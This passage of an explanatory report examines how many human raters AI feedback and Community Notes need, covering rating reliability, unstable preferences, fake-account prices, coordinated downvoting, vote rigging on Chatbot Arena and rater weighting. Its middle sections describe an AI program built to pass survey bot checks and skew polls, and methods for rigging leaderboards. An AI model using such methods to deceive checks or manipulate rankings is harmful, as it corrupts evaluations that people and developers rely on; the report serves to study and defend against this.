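Adding items does not reduce the middle term. If leniency has a standard deviation of 10 points, it alone contributes a standard error of 1.6 points with 40 raters and 1.0 with 100.

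In a May 2026 follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues tested how much this matters by resampling the real DICES ratings in two ways. They either drew new raters for each conversation or kept the same raters across all conversations. For mean absolute error, which measures the gap between the human and model splits, the smallest sufficient budget was 1,000 ratings either way. But keeping the same raters raised the best number of ratings per conversation from 40 to 100, which cut the number of conversations from 25 to 10.

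The researchers reported the K that gave the strongest evidence, not the lowest K that would be enough, so 40 ratings might work. The best K could be higher than 100, because that was the highest they tried.

The follow-up also casts doubt on relying on one rating per item for accuracy. On DICES, accuracy now needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 per conversation, whether or not the researchers tracked raters. On a dataset of toxic comments, one rating per comment remained best for accuracy, but accounting for how raters worked through batches of 20 comments raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

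Smaller differences between models were much harder to detect. When the researchers randomised 20% of the worse model's answers instead of 30%, and kept the same raters throughout, the number of DICES ratings needed to find a significant difference in mean absolute error rose from 1,000 to 2,500. The difference in accuracy wasn't significant even with 50,000 ratings.

### Why another study needed only three or four raters

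Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, reached a much lower number. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two answers, and had 94 people in the US rate the answers from 1 to 100. Some read the answers and others heard them in a synthetic voice, and each answer got about nine ratings in each format.

They measured reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the answers instead of differences between the raters. If r is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of K ratings is:

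reliability = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

One rating had a reliability of 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. The formula then gives:

| Ratings per answer | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

By a common convention, a reliability of 0.5 is moderate and 0.75 is good. Three or four raters are therefore enough for moderate reliability, and about nine are enough for good reliability or close to it.

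Broukhim and colleagues wanted a reliable average rating for each answer, whereas the simulations measured whether a test could distinguish two models, often by comparing the full range of opinion. An average can be reliable even when people are deeply divided. If half the public gives an answer 0 and half gives it 100, large panels will consistently average near 50, just as they would if everyone gave it 50.

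The material was also much less contentious than that in DICES, which consists of attempts to provoke a chatbot. Broukhim and colleagues used prompts from PRISM's unguided conversations and removed anything offensive or distressing. "Moderate" is an undemanding standard, since at 0.5 half of the variation in the averages still comes from the raters. Three or four raters may therefore be enough to score everyday answers roughly, but this is weak evidence about how many a developer needs for questions of safety or politics.

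Their data also suggest that K shouldn't be the same for every item. When an AI judge gave the two answers very different scores, one person's rating picked the same winner as the full panel 76–78% of the time. When the AI scores were close, it did so only 49–52% of the time, no better than chance. They suggest two raters for the easy pairs and three for the rest. A developer could use the same approach with more raters for contentious material.

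The number of raters matters most for close decisions. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether an AI judge's labels are good enough to replace a human rater's. The researchers ran it on six datasets where people often disagree. In six cases, an AI judge failed with three human raters per item but passed with ten. All six cases were borderline, and three were on DICES. The researchers also recommend at least 100 items, far more than the handful favoured in some of the simulations.

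### When there is no stable preference to measure

All these calculations assume that each rating reflects a preference the rater actually holds. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often untrue. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

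Ghafouri and colleagues examined pairs of ratings in PRISM in which the same person had scored the same or nearly the same exchange. In 20% of the pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 44 such cases in which the prompt and answer were identical, judging 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

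These cases don't show that most ratings are meaningless. The 44 were chosen because the scores differed. PRISM participants also rated several answers side by side, so the same greeting might reasonably score lower next to a friendlier one.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, tests the effect of wording more directly. People rated how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing, 16.7% of rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

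Adding raters can't fix this, because it only measures the mixture of settled and unstable answers more precisely. Suppose half the population has a settled view of a request, and 70% of these people consider it harmful. The other half has no settled view, and technical wording leads only 20% of them to call it harmful. Overall, 45% will say "harmful". Ten raters might produce a majority either way, but 10,000 will almost certainly produce a majority for "not harmful", even though most people with a settled view consider the request harmful. If the second half answered at random instead, 60% overall would say "harmful". The majority would then be right, but the developer would underestimate how much the people with settled views agree.

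A diversity threshold wouldn't help much either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in their answers, so unstable answers probably come from every group.

In PluriHarms, the errors leaned in one direction. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and excluding the least consistent people changed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. The new labels aren't necessarily better, because a person who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent, and filtering for consistency may therefore favour people who call everything harmful. DICES removed raters who gave every conversation the same label for a similar reason.

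Ghafouri and colleagues say that raters who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, so ordinary quality checks would not remove the problem. In PRISM-X, careful participants scored four models and then ranked them in the same session, and their scores and rankings agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. Some of those models may have been nearly tied, but a developer still can't expect different raters to agree with each other more often than each rater agrees with themselves.

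The remedy is to ask some people the same question again, which a threshold on the number of raters doesn't require. A developer collecting 1,000 ratings could use 100 for repeated items, reword some of them, and add a "no preference" option. Ghafouri and colleagues think even a small set of repeats would be informative, but they don't know how many are enough or whether removing unstable answers would produce a better reward model.

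## Can a threshold hold when participants are fake or coordinated?

The calculations so far assume that each rating comes from a different person giving their own opinion, even if that opinion is unstable. On an open website, one person may control many accounts, and many real people may rate an item as instructed. Identity checks can reduce the number of fake accounts, but they don't stop real people from coordinating.

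### The price of another identity

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is about networks of computers that store copies of each other's files. Keeping five copies of a file doesn't protect it if one attacker secretly runs all five computers. Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to certify identities, an attacker can pose as several participants, except under conditions that large networks can't realistically meet.

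Without an authority, the members of a network can check newcomers in only two ways. They can test newcomers directly, for example by making each one solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine to create as many identities as they like. Members can also rely on existing members to vouch for newcomers. But if each newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, three dishonest members can admit any number of fakes.

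The same problem arises with human raters, because someone who passes a website's test today can usually pass it again tomorrow under another name. A count threshold therefore makes an attack more expensive without making it impossible:

cost of an attack = votes needed × price per accepted identity

Vendors sell these identities openly. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to get a fake account past a text-message check. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan. A rule requiring 1,000 raters with American phone numbers would therefore cost about $260 to satisfy with fakes. The cost is higher if the buyer also has to pay for accounts that fail the check. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's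 service worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. At 26 cents per attempt, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first vendor and about 29 cents from the second.

The number of fake votes an attacker needs depends on the attacker's goal. In the car-ban example, nine of twelve raters preferred answer A, and the developer required 70% agreement. If we ignore the regional requirement, one fake vote for B would cut A's share to 69% and block the label. Getting "B is better" into the training data would take 18 fake votes. At American prices, blocking the label would cost 26 cents and reversing it would cost $4.68. A strict agreement threshold can therefore help an attacker who is satisfied with the default outcome.

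### Why diversity costs more

A diversity threshold makes faking participation more expensive if some groups are harder to join than others. Forty UK accounts would cost about $4. If a rule required ten accounts each from the US, the UK, Japan and Australia, they would cost about $85, with Australian accounts averaging $3.24 each. That is more than twenty times as much, but a political campaign could easily afford it. Many vendors also offer ways to disguise an account's country.

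Community Notes estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, which are harder to buy than a phone number. An attacker who wants to imitate support from both sides must first build a rating history for each account. If each history took an hour of work at $10 an hour, 100 accounts would cost about $1,000, compared with $10 to pass X's phone checks. Automation could reduce that cost, though, and the attacker can reuse each account.

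New accounts weaken this protection because the model treats them as neutral. In the simplified version of Community Notes, ten neutral supporters were enough to get a note published. An attacker might therefore do better with ten accounts that have no clear politics than with ten that convincingly pose as partisans. X's minimum of ten ratings per rater and its random-invitation check limit this attack.

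The threshold does much less to stop an attacker from suppressing a note. Suppose five raters at each end of the axis have found a note helpful, so it scores 0.46. Two unhelpful ratings from neutral accounts lower the score to 0.35, and two from accounts both at one end of the axis lower it to 0.36. Both scores are below 0.39, the level at which X withdraws the note. The attacker needs more accounts when more honest raters support the note. With 50 supporters at each end instead of five, the attacker would need 26 neutral accounts.

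### Real people acting together

In March 2025 a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a Community Note as not helpful. The note corrected the channel's post on X claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. X had displayed the note about three hours after someone proposed it. About a day later, the note lost its Helpful status. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, found at least twenty other cases in which Shadow of Ezra or another channel, The General, urged subscribers to vote down notes on its posts.

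We can't be sure the request brought the note down. The investigation doesn't establish how many subscribers were Community Notes contributors, and opponents often start rating a note once they see it. But even 30 contributors among the 160,000 subscribers could have been enough if they did as they were told.

Indicator investigated a smaller and more persistent effort during the 2024 UK election. Five accounts worked to remove notes from 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others connected to the Conservative Party. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts and proposed notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. An unusually high proportion of the targeted notes lost their Helpful status. Other Conservative supporters may also have disliked the notes, so the five accounts may not have caused all the removals. Some of the group's objections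 were correct, and Indicator couldn't determine who ran the accounts.

Those accounts might have belonged to one person or to five friends. A perfect identity check would have limited one person to a single vote, but it wouldn't have stopped five friends from voting together. Platforms also find it harder to say what the friends did wrong. In a referendum, asking supporters to vote No is ordinary campaigning. But Community Notes asks each rater whether a note is helpful, and people who vote on instruction without reading the note haven't answered that question, so a hundred of their votes provide about as much information as the opinion of the person who instructed them.

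Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated sabotage on a larger scale in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They generated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 imaginary raters and ran X's open-source algorithm on them. Some of the raters deliberately marked down notes that were good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this every time, even without coordinating, the algorithm hid all the helpful notes and published only unhelpful ones.

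X's rater filter is supposed to prevent sabotage, and in the simulation it worked while saboteurs were fairly rare. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they could change the results the filter used to evaluate everyone, so it no longer detected them. Saboteurs who aimed only to suppress particular notes could do so when they made up between 5% and 20% of raters.

These simulations probably exaggerate the danger to the whole system. Even with only honest raters, the simulated system hid more than 40% of the helpful notes once each note had a realistic number of ratings. An attacker would have to add about 56,000 accounts to a pool of 412,000 raters to control 12% of it. The phone checks would cost $5,600 at X's average price of ten cents each, but X would have a good chance of noticing so many new contributors. The danger to individual notes is more plausible, because a few dozen people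 could easily make up a fifth of the raters on an obscure post.

A few enthusiasts can also have a lot of influence without breaking any rule. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found that a small minority of users supplied a disproportionate share of ratings. A minimum number of raters per note doesn't prevent this, since the same users can help meet the minimum on thousands of notes.

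### Votes on AI leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks AI models by votes. A visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. In 2025, two research groups tested how many dishonest votes it would take to change the ranking. Both used simulations to avoid disturbing the real ranking.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min et al., 2025) used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) estimated that roughly a thousand votes could promote or demote a model if the site had no protection against bots. Hiding the models' names didn't prevent this, because an attacker could often work out which model had written an answer.

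Hundreds of votes can matter among 1.7 million because a model's rank depends on the gap between it and its neighbours, not on the total number of votes. Suppose two models have each taken part in 20,000 comparisons, and one has won 60.0% of them and the other 59.9%. Winning another 51 comparisons would put the lower model ahead. Requiring 20,000 votes per model ensures a fairly precise estimate for each, but a small number of votes can still reverse the order of two models that are nearly equal.

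The order of nearly equal models isn't very informative even when everyone votes honestly. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing a few votes can change which models rank highest, and finds similar fragility on leaderboards for images, web design and search. A leaderboard could reduce the reward for cheating by listing close models as tied. Huang and colleagues also worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on defences that make an attack considerably more expensive, such as logins and tests for bots. These put off some honest visitors, who may not bother to create an account just to compare two answers.

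### AI programs that answer surveys

Survey companies used to catch fake respondents with questions that careless people and simple bots get wrong. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI program that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. For each survey, the program received an age, education, income and home state, chosen at random to match census figures. It stored its earlier answers and kept later ones consistent with them.

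A diversity threshold based on self-reported traits would be useless against this program, which can supply whatever mix of people the rule requires. When Westwood instructed it to favour Republicans, the share of its answers that supported the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38% to 97%, while the mix of parties it claimed to belong to hardly changed. Its fake Democrats could therefore have helped a Republican position pass a rule that required support from both parties.

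Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls taken in the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents. The race was so close that ordinary sampling error could also have changed the leader. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake respondents.

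The experiment shows that a program can complete a survey once admitted, but getting admitted may be harder. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that companies that manage their own panels track each member's devices and behaviour across many surveys, so a fake member would have to build a believable history and avoid resembling the attacker's other fakes. One of these researchers works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it, but their objection is still a good one. Westwood also says that an attacker would have to create accounts and get them selected. Polls that recruit people by random postal address are probably safe.

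A more common problem may be real participants who ask a chatbot for help. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with their study records. Between December 2022 and February 2026, 68% of them used it on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The rate didn't rise over that period. Twenty-one workers made 64% of the assisted submissions.

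That result is reassuring, although 76.5% of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers couldn't see those conversations. It is less reassuring that more than half of the assisted submissions included AI material in answers about attitudes, preferences or other personal matters, where the researchers presumably wanted the participant's own view. Workers were paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and whose instructions explicitly banned AI.

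Sehgal and colleagues also cite evidence that fully autonomous programs make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. In a poll of 1,599 people, 1% is 16 respondents, which is within Westwood's range for the number needed to change the leader. But those 16 would all have to favour the same candidate, and people who run such programs only to earn money have no reason to arrange that. We can therefore learn little from a low overall rate about the risk from someone who targets a particular poll.

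### Checking phones, ages and people

A phone check takes an honest person a few seconds and reduces their privacy. It excludes people without a phone and may deter those who fear being identified, such as critics of a repressive government. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Phone checks therefore work best where governments make anonymous numbers hard to get, but they also expose honest users most in those places.

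A minimum account age prevents an attacker from using accounts created in response to today's news. It also keeps out everyone else who joined recently, including people who joined to correct that news. The rule gives existing accounts a resale value, and some vendors in the Cambridge study sell them. An attacker can also create accounts now and wait until they are old enough.

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more direct way to address the problem of extra identities. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them one digital "personhood credential". The person can then use it to prove to a website that they are a person without revealing who they are. The website can limit them to one account, and two websites can't compare records to find out that they share a user.

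The credential issuer is the trusted authority that Douceur thought necessary. Someone has to decide who can issue credentials, and an issuer can wrongly refuse people or give credentials to people who don't exist. Accepting several issuers reduces the power of each, but a person could then get a credential from every one of them and might have five accounts on a website that accepts five issuers.

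The best-known system of this kind is World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It scans people's irises, which makes it hard for anyone to register twice, but many people don't want to give a company these scans. In March 2024, Spain's data-protection agency ordered the project to stop collecting personal data there.

A credential also can't show who is making its holder's decisions. The holder may rent it to a campaign, copy answers from a chatbot, or vote the way a Telegram channel told them to. The formula for the cost of an attack still applies, but the price of an identity is now whatever it takes to persuade a real person to lend theirs. That is probably much more than ten cents, but it might still be low in poor countries.

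### Inviting people at random

Random invitations, which X already uses for some notes, prevent an organised group from choosing where to vote. Suppose 1,000 coordinated people belong to a pool of a million contributors. They could overwhelm almost any note that is open to all raters. If X instead invited eight contributors at random, the chance of including any of the 1,000 would be less than 1%.

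Random invitations, unlike identity checks, are therefore effective against real people acting together. They are less effective if an attacker can add many fake accounts to the pool. If 12% of the pool is fake, eight random raters will include about one fake on average. But if every fake account responds to its invitation and only one in five real people does, fakes will supply 41% of the ratings.

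Random invitations work best with some check on who joins the pool. They take time, and they may bring in people who know or care little about the subject.

### Giving some raters more weight

To give more influence to raters with an informative record, Goyal and colleagues add a number, q, for each rater to the Community Notes formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + (q_u × i_n) + (f_u × f_n)

Everything else is the same as in the core model. The number q measures how closely a rater's judgments follow the notes' scores once the program has removed the rater's leniency and viewpoint. Someone who rates good notes higher than bad ones, whichever side the notes favour, gets a high q. Someone who votes randomly or purely by party gets a low one. With the other values held fixed, the note's score becomes:

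note intercept = sum of (q × viewpoint-adjusted rating) / (sum of q² + penalty weight)

In the earlier example of suppression, two unhelpful ratings lowered a note's score from 0.46 to 0.35. If those two raters had a q of 0.48 and everyone else had a q of 1, the note would score 0.42 and stay up.

Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to 45 million ratings of about 365,000 notes, covering the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Raters' influence varied modestly, from at most 0.48 times the usual level for the lowest 1% to at least 1.45 times for the highest 1%. To check that these differences were real, the researchers split each person's ratings into two random halves and measured sensitivity to quality in each. The two measurements correlated at 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings, but at only 0.33 among those with 20 to 50. So the method can identify good raters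 fairly well among the most active people, but much less well among occasional raters.

They then tested how quickly the scores settled. For notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, they calculated scores from smaller random samples of those ratings and compared them with the notes' scores two days after the test period. The new method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the core model for the same accuracy. For example, it was as accurate with about 56 ratings as the core model was with 80. This would be useful because the system's corrections often arrive too late.

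"Accuracy" here means agreement with the same method's later score, so a method that quickly settled on the wrong answer would also count as accurate. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested the new method on artificial ratings of notes whose true quality they knew. Its error was about 6% lower than the core model's with no bad raters, and about 26% lower with 30% bad raters. However, they generated the ratings with their own model of how people rate, which gives the method an advantage it might not have in practice.

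They also added simulated attacks to the real data. In each of 100 groups, 10 to 80 raters from one side of the axis marked the same number of well-rated notes from the other side as unhelpful. They measured displacement, the average squared change in the targeted notes' standardised scores.

| Attackers per group | Displacement, core model | Displacement, new method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
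| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% |

The attacks still worked, but they moved the scores less. Each targeted note already had at least 200 ratings, so the test doesn't cover attacks on a new note with only ten ratings. Goyal and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could rate honestly for a while to earn a high q, then use it to attack a few notes.

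An attacker can escape a low q by opening a new account, because new raters start at 1. A platform could instead start everyone at zero and make them earn influence. That would make fake accounts much less useful, but it would slow the system down and give real newcomers almost no say at first.

In September 2022, Community Notes began scoring contributors on how often their ratings matched the final results, and new contributors needed a good score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encouraged honest people in the minority to vote the way they expected the majority to vote. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there were closer to the centre. People in the minority also rated fewer notes on controversial topics, relative to everyone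 else.

This evidence fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. They treated 1 October 2022 as the start of the new policy, but Elon Musk bought Twitter later that month, which may have affected who took part and what they argued about.

One proposal is to weight people by the stability of their ratings instead of by agreement. A program fits the core model, measures how far each person's ratings usually are from the model's predictions, and gives more weight to people whose ratings are closer. A person who always disagrees with the majority in a predictable way keeps their influence. In a test on a year of ratings, this reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%.

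Predictable raters aren't always good ones. A rater's weight is one divided by the average squared error in predicting their ratings. Suppose the typical error is 0.1 for a partisan who always votes with their own side, and 0.3 for a thoughtful person who judges each note separately. The partisan's weight is 100 and the thoughtful person's is 11. Goyal and colleagues tested this kind of weighting, though not this proposal, and found that it gave much more influence to raters at the political extremes. An account that marks everything as unhelpful would also get a high weight, because it is very predictable.

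Goyal and colleagues' method avoids that mistake, but it partly brings back the pressure to agree. A doctor who spots an error in a popular medical note may lose influence if the other raters miss it. Goyal and colleagues expect the doctor to regain influence once more people learn the truth, which may not happen if the note is about an obscure drug. There is better evidence that their method resists manipulation, since Alimohammadi and colleagues tested how well their own method predicts ratings, not how well it resists an attack. Both groups used past or artificial ratings, so neither could observe how attackers behave once they know the new rule.

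## What does a breadth threshold add to AI training data, and what does it distort?

A threshold can distort what a model learns even when every rater is real and honest. Suppose a developer has 100 pairs of answers, with 80% of the raters in group A and 20% in group B. The groups agree on 60 pairs and disagree sharply on the other 40.

| Pairs | Group A prefers X | Group B prefers X | All raters prefer X |
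|---|---|---|---|
| 60 agreed | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 40 contested | 90% | 10% | 74% |

If the developer requires 70% agreement among all raters, all 100 pairs pass, and X is labeled the better answer in each. The labels don't show that group B disagreed. A model that always gives answer X will please group A 90% of the time. It will please group B 90% of the time on the agreed pairs and 10% of the time on the contested ones, or 58% across all pairs.

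If the developer instead requires 60% agreement within each group, the 40 contested pairs drop out. Group B no longer loses those votes, but the model learns nothing from them. When a Community Note fails, no note appears, but a chatbot still has to reply when someone raises a contested subject. The reward model will score its replies using whatever it learned from the other 60 pairs. If X was the longer answer in 45 of those, the reward model may have learned that longer is better. The chatbot's position on a contested question could then depend on which side takes more words to explain.

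The developer could also skip the threshold and train on every individual vote. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% preference for X corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and a 74% preference to a difference of 1.05. The smaller difference reflects the disagreement but fits neither group, since group A's votes alone would give 2.2 and group B's −2.2.

### Principles chosen by the public

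There is better evidence that broad input can improve AI systems than that thresholds do. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults in 2023 to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, except that the organisers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

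They used the principles in Constitutional AI, a training method in which an AI model compares answers using written instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public therefore voted on general principles instead of thousands of pairs of answers.

Participants voted on Polis, and 275 statements remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals. The researchers ranked these by Polis score, which multiplies a statement's approval rates in the groups that the software finds. Anthropic's existing principles contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, which put the cutoff at 0.723. Polis found two groups, so a statement with equal support in both needed about 85% approval in each.

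*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because a statement needed at least 72% approval in each group to pass, so neither group could outvote the other. But the rule does not protect a minority within a group from being outvoted.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own, keeping everything else the same. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well at maths and general knowledge. So a broad group of people can write principles that work. It is less clear that the threshold helped, because Huang and colleagues didn't train a model on a looser or stricter selection, or on the statements with the most approval overall. The participants also agreed about most things, with a median statement score of 0.70, so there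 were few bitter disputes to settle with a threshold.

They also had no direct measure of whether the finished model followed its principles. People who agree that a chatbot should be "respectful" may still disagree about whether a particular reply is respectful.

### Statements written for a group

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes statements that people with different views can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants in the UK.

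Typically, five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how each person would rank them. The program combines the predicted rankings with a ranked-choice voting method that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Participants rank the best drafts and criticise the winner, and the program repeats the process with their criticisms.

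In 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some training and a financial incentive, so professionals might have done better. Participants' views also moved closer together after the machine's mediation, which did not happen when they only exchanged opinions.

The Habermas Machine has no pass mark. The top-ranked statement wins even if everybody dislikes it, so these experiments can't show whether a threshold would help. They do show the value of predicting each person's opinion separately. When the researchers removed parts of the system, the simulated election turned out to contribute most to the statements' popularity, according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

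The majority did not dominate these statements. The first drafts represented majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority more than its share. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a philosophical objection that is harder to test. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, since Habermas did not think that discussion should be steered towards agreement. A group may learn more from a clear account of why it disagrees than from a statement everyone can endorse.

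### Notes that pass a simulated vote

*Supernotes* (De, Bakker et al., 2024) came closer to testing a threshold. Its program combines several unsuccessful Community Notes on a post into one that should appeal to more people. A language model writes 100 candidates for each post. A second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, predicts how a random jury of raters would judge each candidate, and the Community Notes formula turns the predictions into a score. The program discards candidates that are argumentative, speculative or badly sourced and selects the one with the highest score from the rest. The experiment used only posts whose selected note scored above 0.40, the cutoff on X.

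The researchers then showed the winning notes to 42 people, half on the left and half on the right. Participants preferred the new note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time. But the scores calculated from their ratings averaged only 0.32 for the new notes, compared with 0.24 for the existing ones. The program had predicted that every new note would pass, but their average was well below the passing score.

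Picking the best of 100 predictions should produce some shortfall. If all 100 candidates deserve a score of 0.30 and the predictions have independent random errors of about 0.05, the highest prediction will average about 0.43, so a mediocre note will usually appear to pass. Part of the gap may also arise because each note received only about five real ratings, and the formula pulls scores based on few ratings towards zero.

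In a further experiment, participants preferred the selected notes to randomly chosen candidates 61.5% of the time, so the selection process helped. But because that comparison tested the simulated jury and the quality filters together, it can't show whether a jury that rewards agreement across viewpoints chooses better notes than one that simply counts votes.

### Training on the community's ratings

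A program that uses predicted ratings to choose among finished notes could also use them to train the model that writes the notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of people would rate a new note, calculate the note intercept those ratings would produce, and use the intercept as the reward:

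reward = expected note intercept, given the predicted ratings of a varied set of raters

This has no pass mark either, because a note scoring 0.60 earns more reward than one scoring 0.41. It was a proposal, not an experiment. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, which trains a model on which papers other scientists cite.

X now trains its own note writer, the Community Writer, on Community Notes data. It uses two versions of the language model Grok, one with extra training on what people previously found helpful. Another customised Grok model predicts whether a draft will reach Helpful status and rejects those that probably won't. Because "Helpful" means that a note passed the breadth threshold, the threshold affects the training labels.

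Miller and colleagues report that 29% of ratings on Community Writer notes went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for notes by X's top writers. That is good for volunteers, who don't want to waste their time. But they judge the system by its notes' status and the ratings those notes used, not the notes' accuracy. They also compare the whole system with other writers, so it is unclear how much the special training contributed.

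### Lost lessons on contested questions

X's system has a problem similar to the one with the 40 contested pairs. Before the system writes anything, a model predicts whether a post will receive a Helpful note. The model is trained on whether each past post had one, so a post that needed no correction gets the same label as a false claim on which raters deadlocked, such as those about the Los Angeles election. The model can therefore learn to avoid both kinds of post.

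In the largest feed of candidate posts, this model passes only 17% to the writers. Most of the rest probably need no note. But the model discarded about a quarter of the posts in that feed where a human-written note became Helpful. We don't know how many of the discarded posts were controversial, because the model also skips posts that few people will see.

A different loss occurs when several answers are acceptable but the developer records only the winner. If 80% of people find answer A acceptable and 75% find answer B acceptable, A may win a vote. The training data then treat B the same as an answer that nobody would accept. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that choosing one winner can conceal well-supported alternatives, and gives examples of discarded answers that made sense from a local, practical or cultural perspective. This can happen without any threshold, but a strict one makes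 it worse if the developer also discards the vote counts.

People's value judgments can also be lost at the writing stage. Since February 2026, X has offered Collaborative Notes, which an AI drafts and then revises using volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed 19,146 of these notes and 211,850 pieces of feedback. The AI was most likely to adopt factual corrections and extra context, and rarely adopted subjective judgments about policy. That is probably right for a fact-check, but it would be a poor way to train a chatbot to discuss abortion, because value judgments are much of what the developer needs to know.

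### A pull towards bland answers

Suppose 85% of one group and 50% of another approve of a frank answer, while 65% of each group approve of a vague one. If the groups are equal in size, the frank answer has more support overall, 67.5% against 65%. But if the threshold is 60% approval in each group, only the vague answer passes. A model trained on many such results may learn to give vague answers.

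Li and colleagues expect their own method to have this problem. They warn that a model rewarded only for its predicted score would quickly settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They propose also rewarding novelty, which might work, though a developer would have to stop the model from earning that reward with notes that are merely odd. They didn't measure the drift toward blandness or the effect of rewarding novelty.

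The evidence from the public's constitution, whose principles had broad agreement, is mixed. The model trained on it declined to give political opinions more often than the model trained on Anthropic's own principles, and its answers matched those of every American political group less closely, by two to three percentage points. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists agree that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues attribute both results to the public's emphasis on objectivity.

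AI-written notes also seem to appeal most to people in the middle. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own note writer on X for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, they estimated the AI's advantage for a rater with factor f as:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

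Negative factors are on the left and positive ones on the right. A rater with a factor of zero scored AI notes about 0.10 higher. This advantage disappeared at about 0.55 on the right, but only at about −1 on the left.

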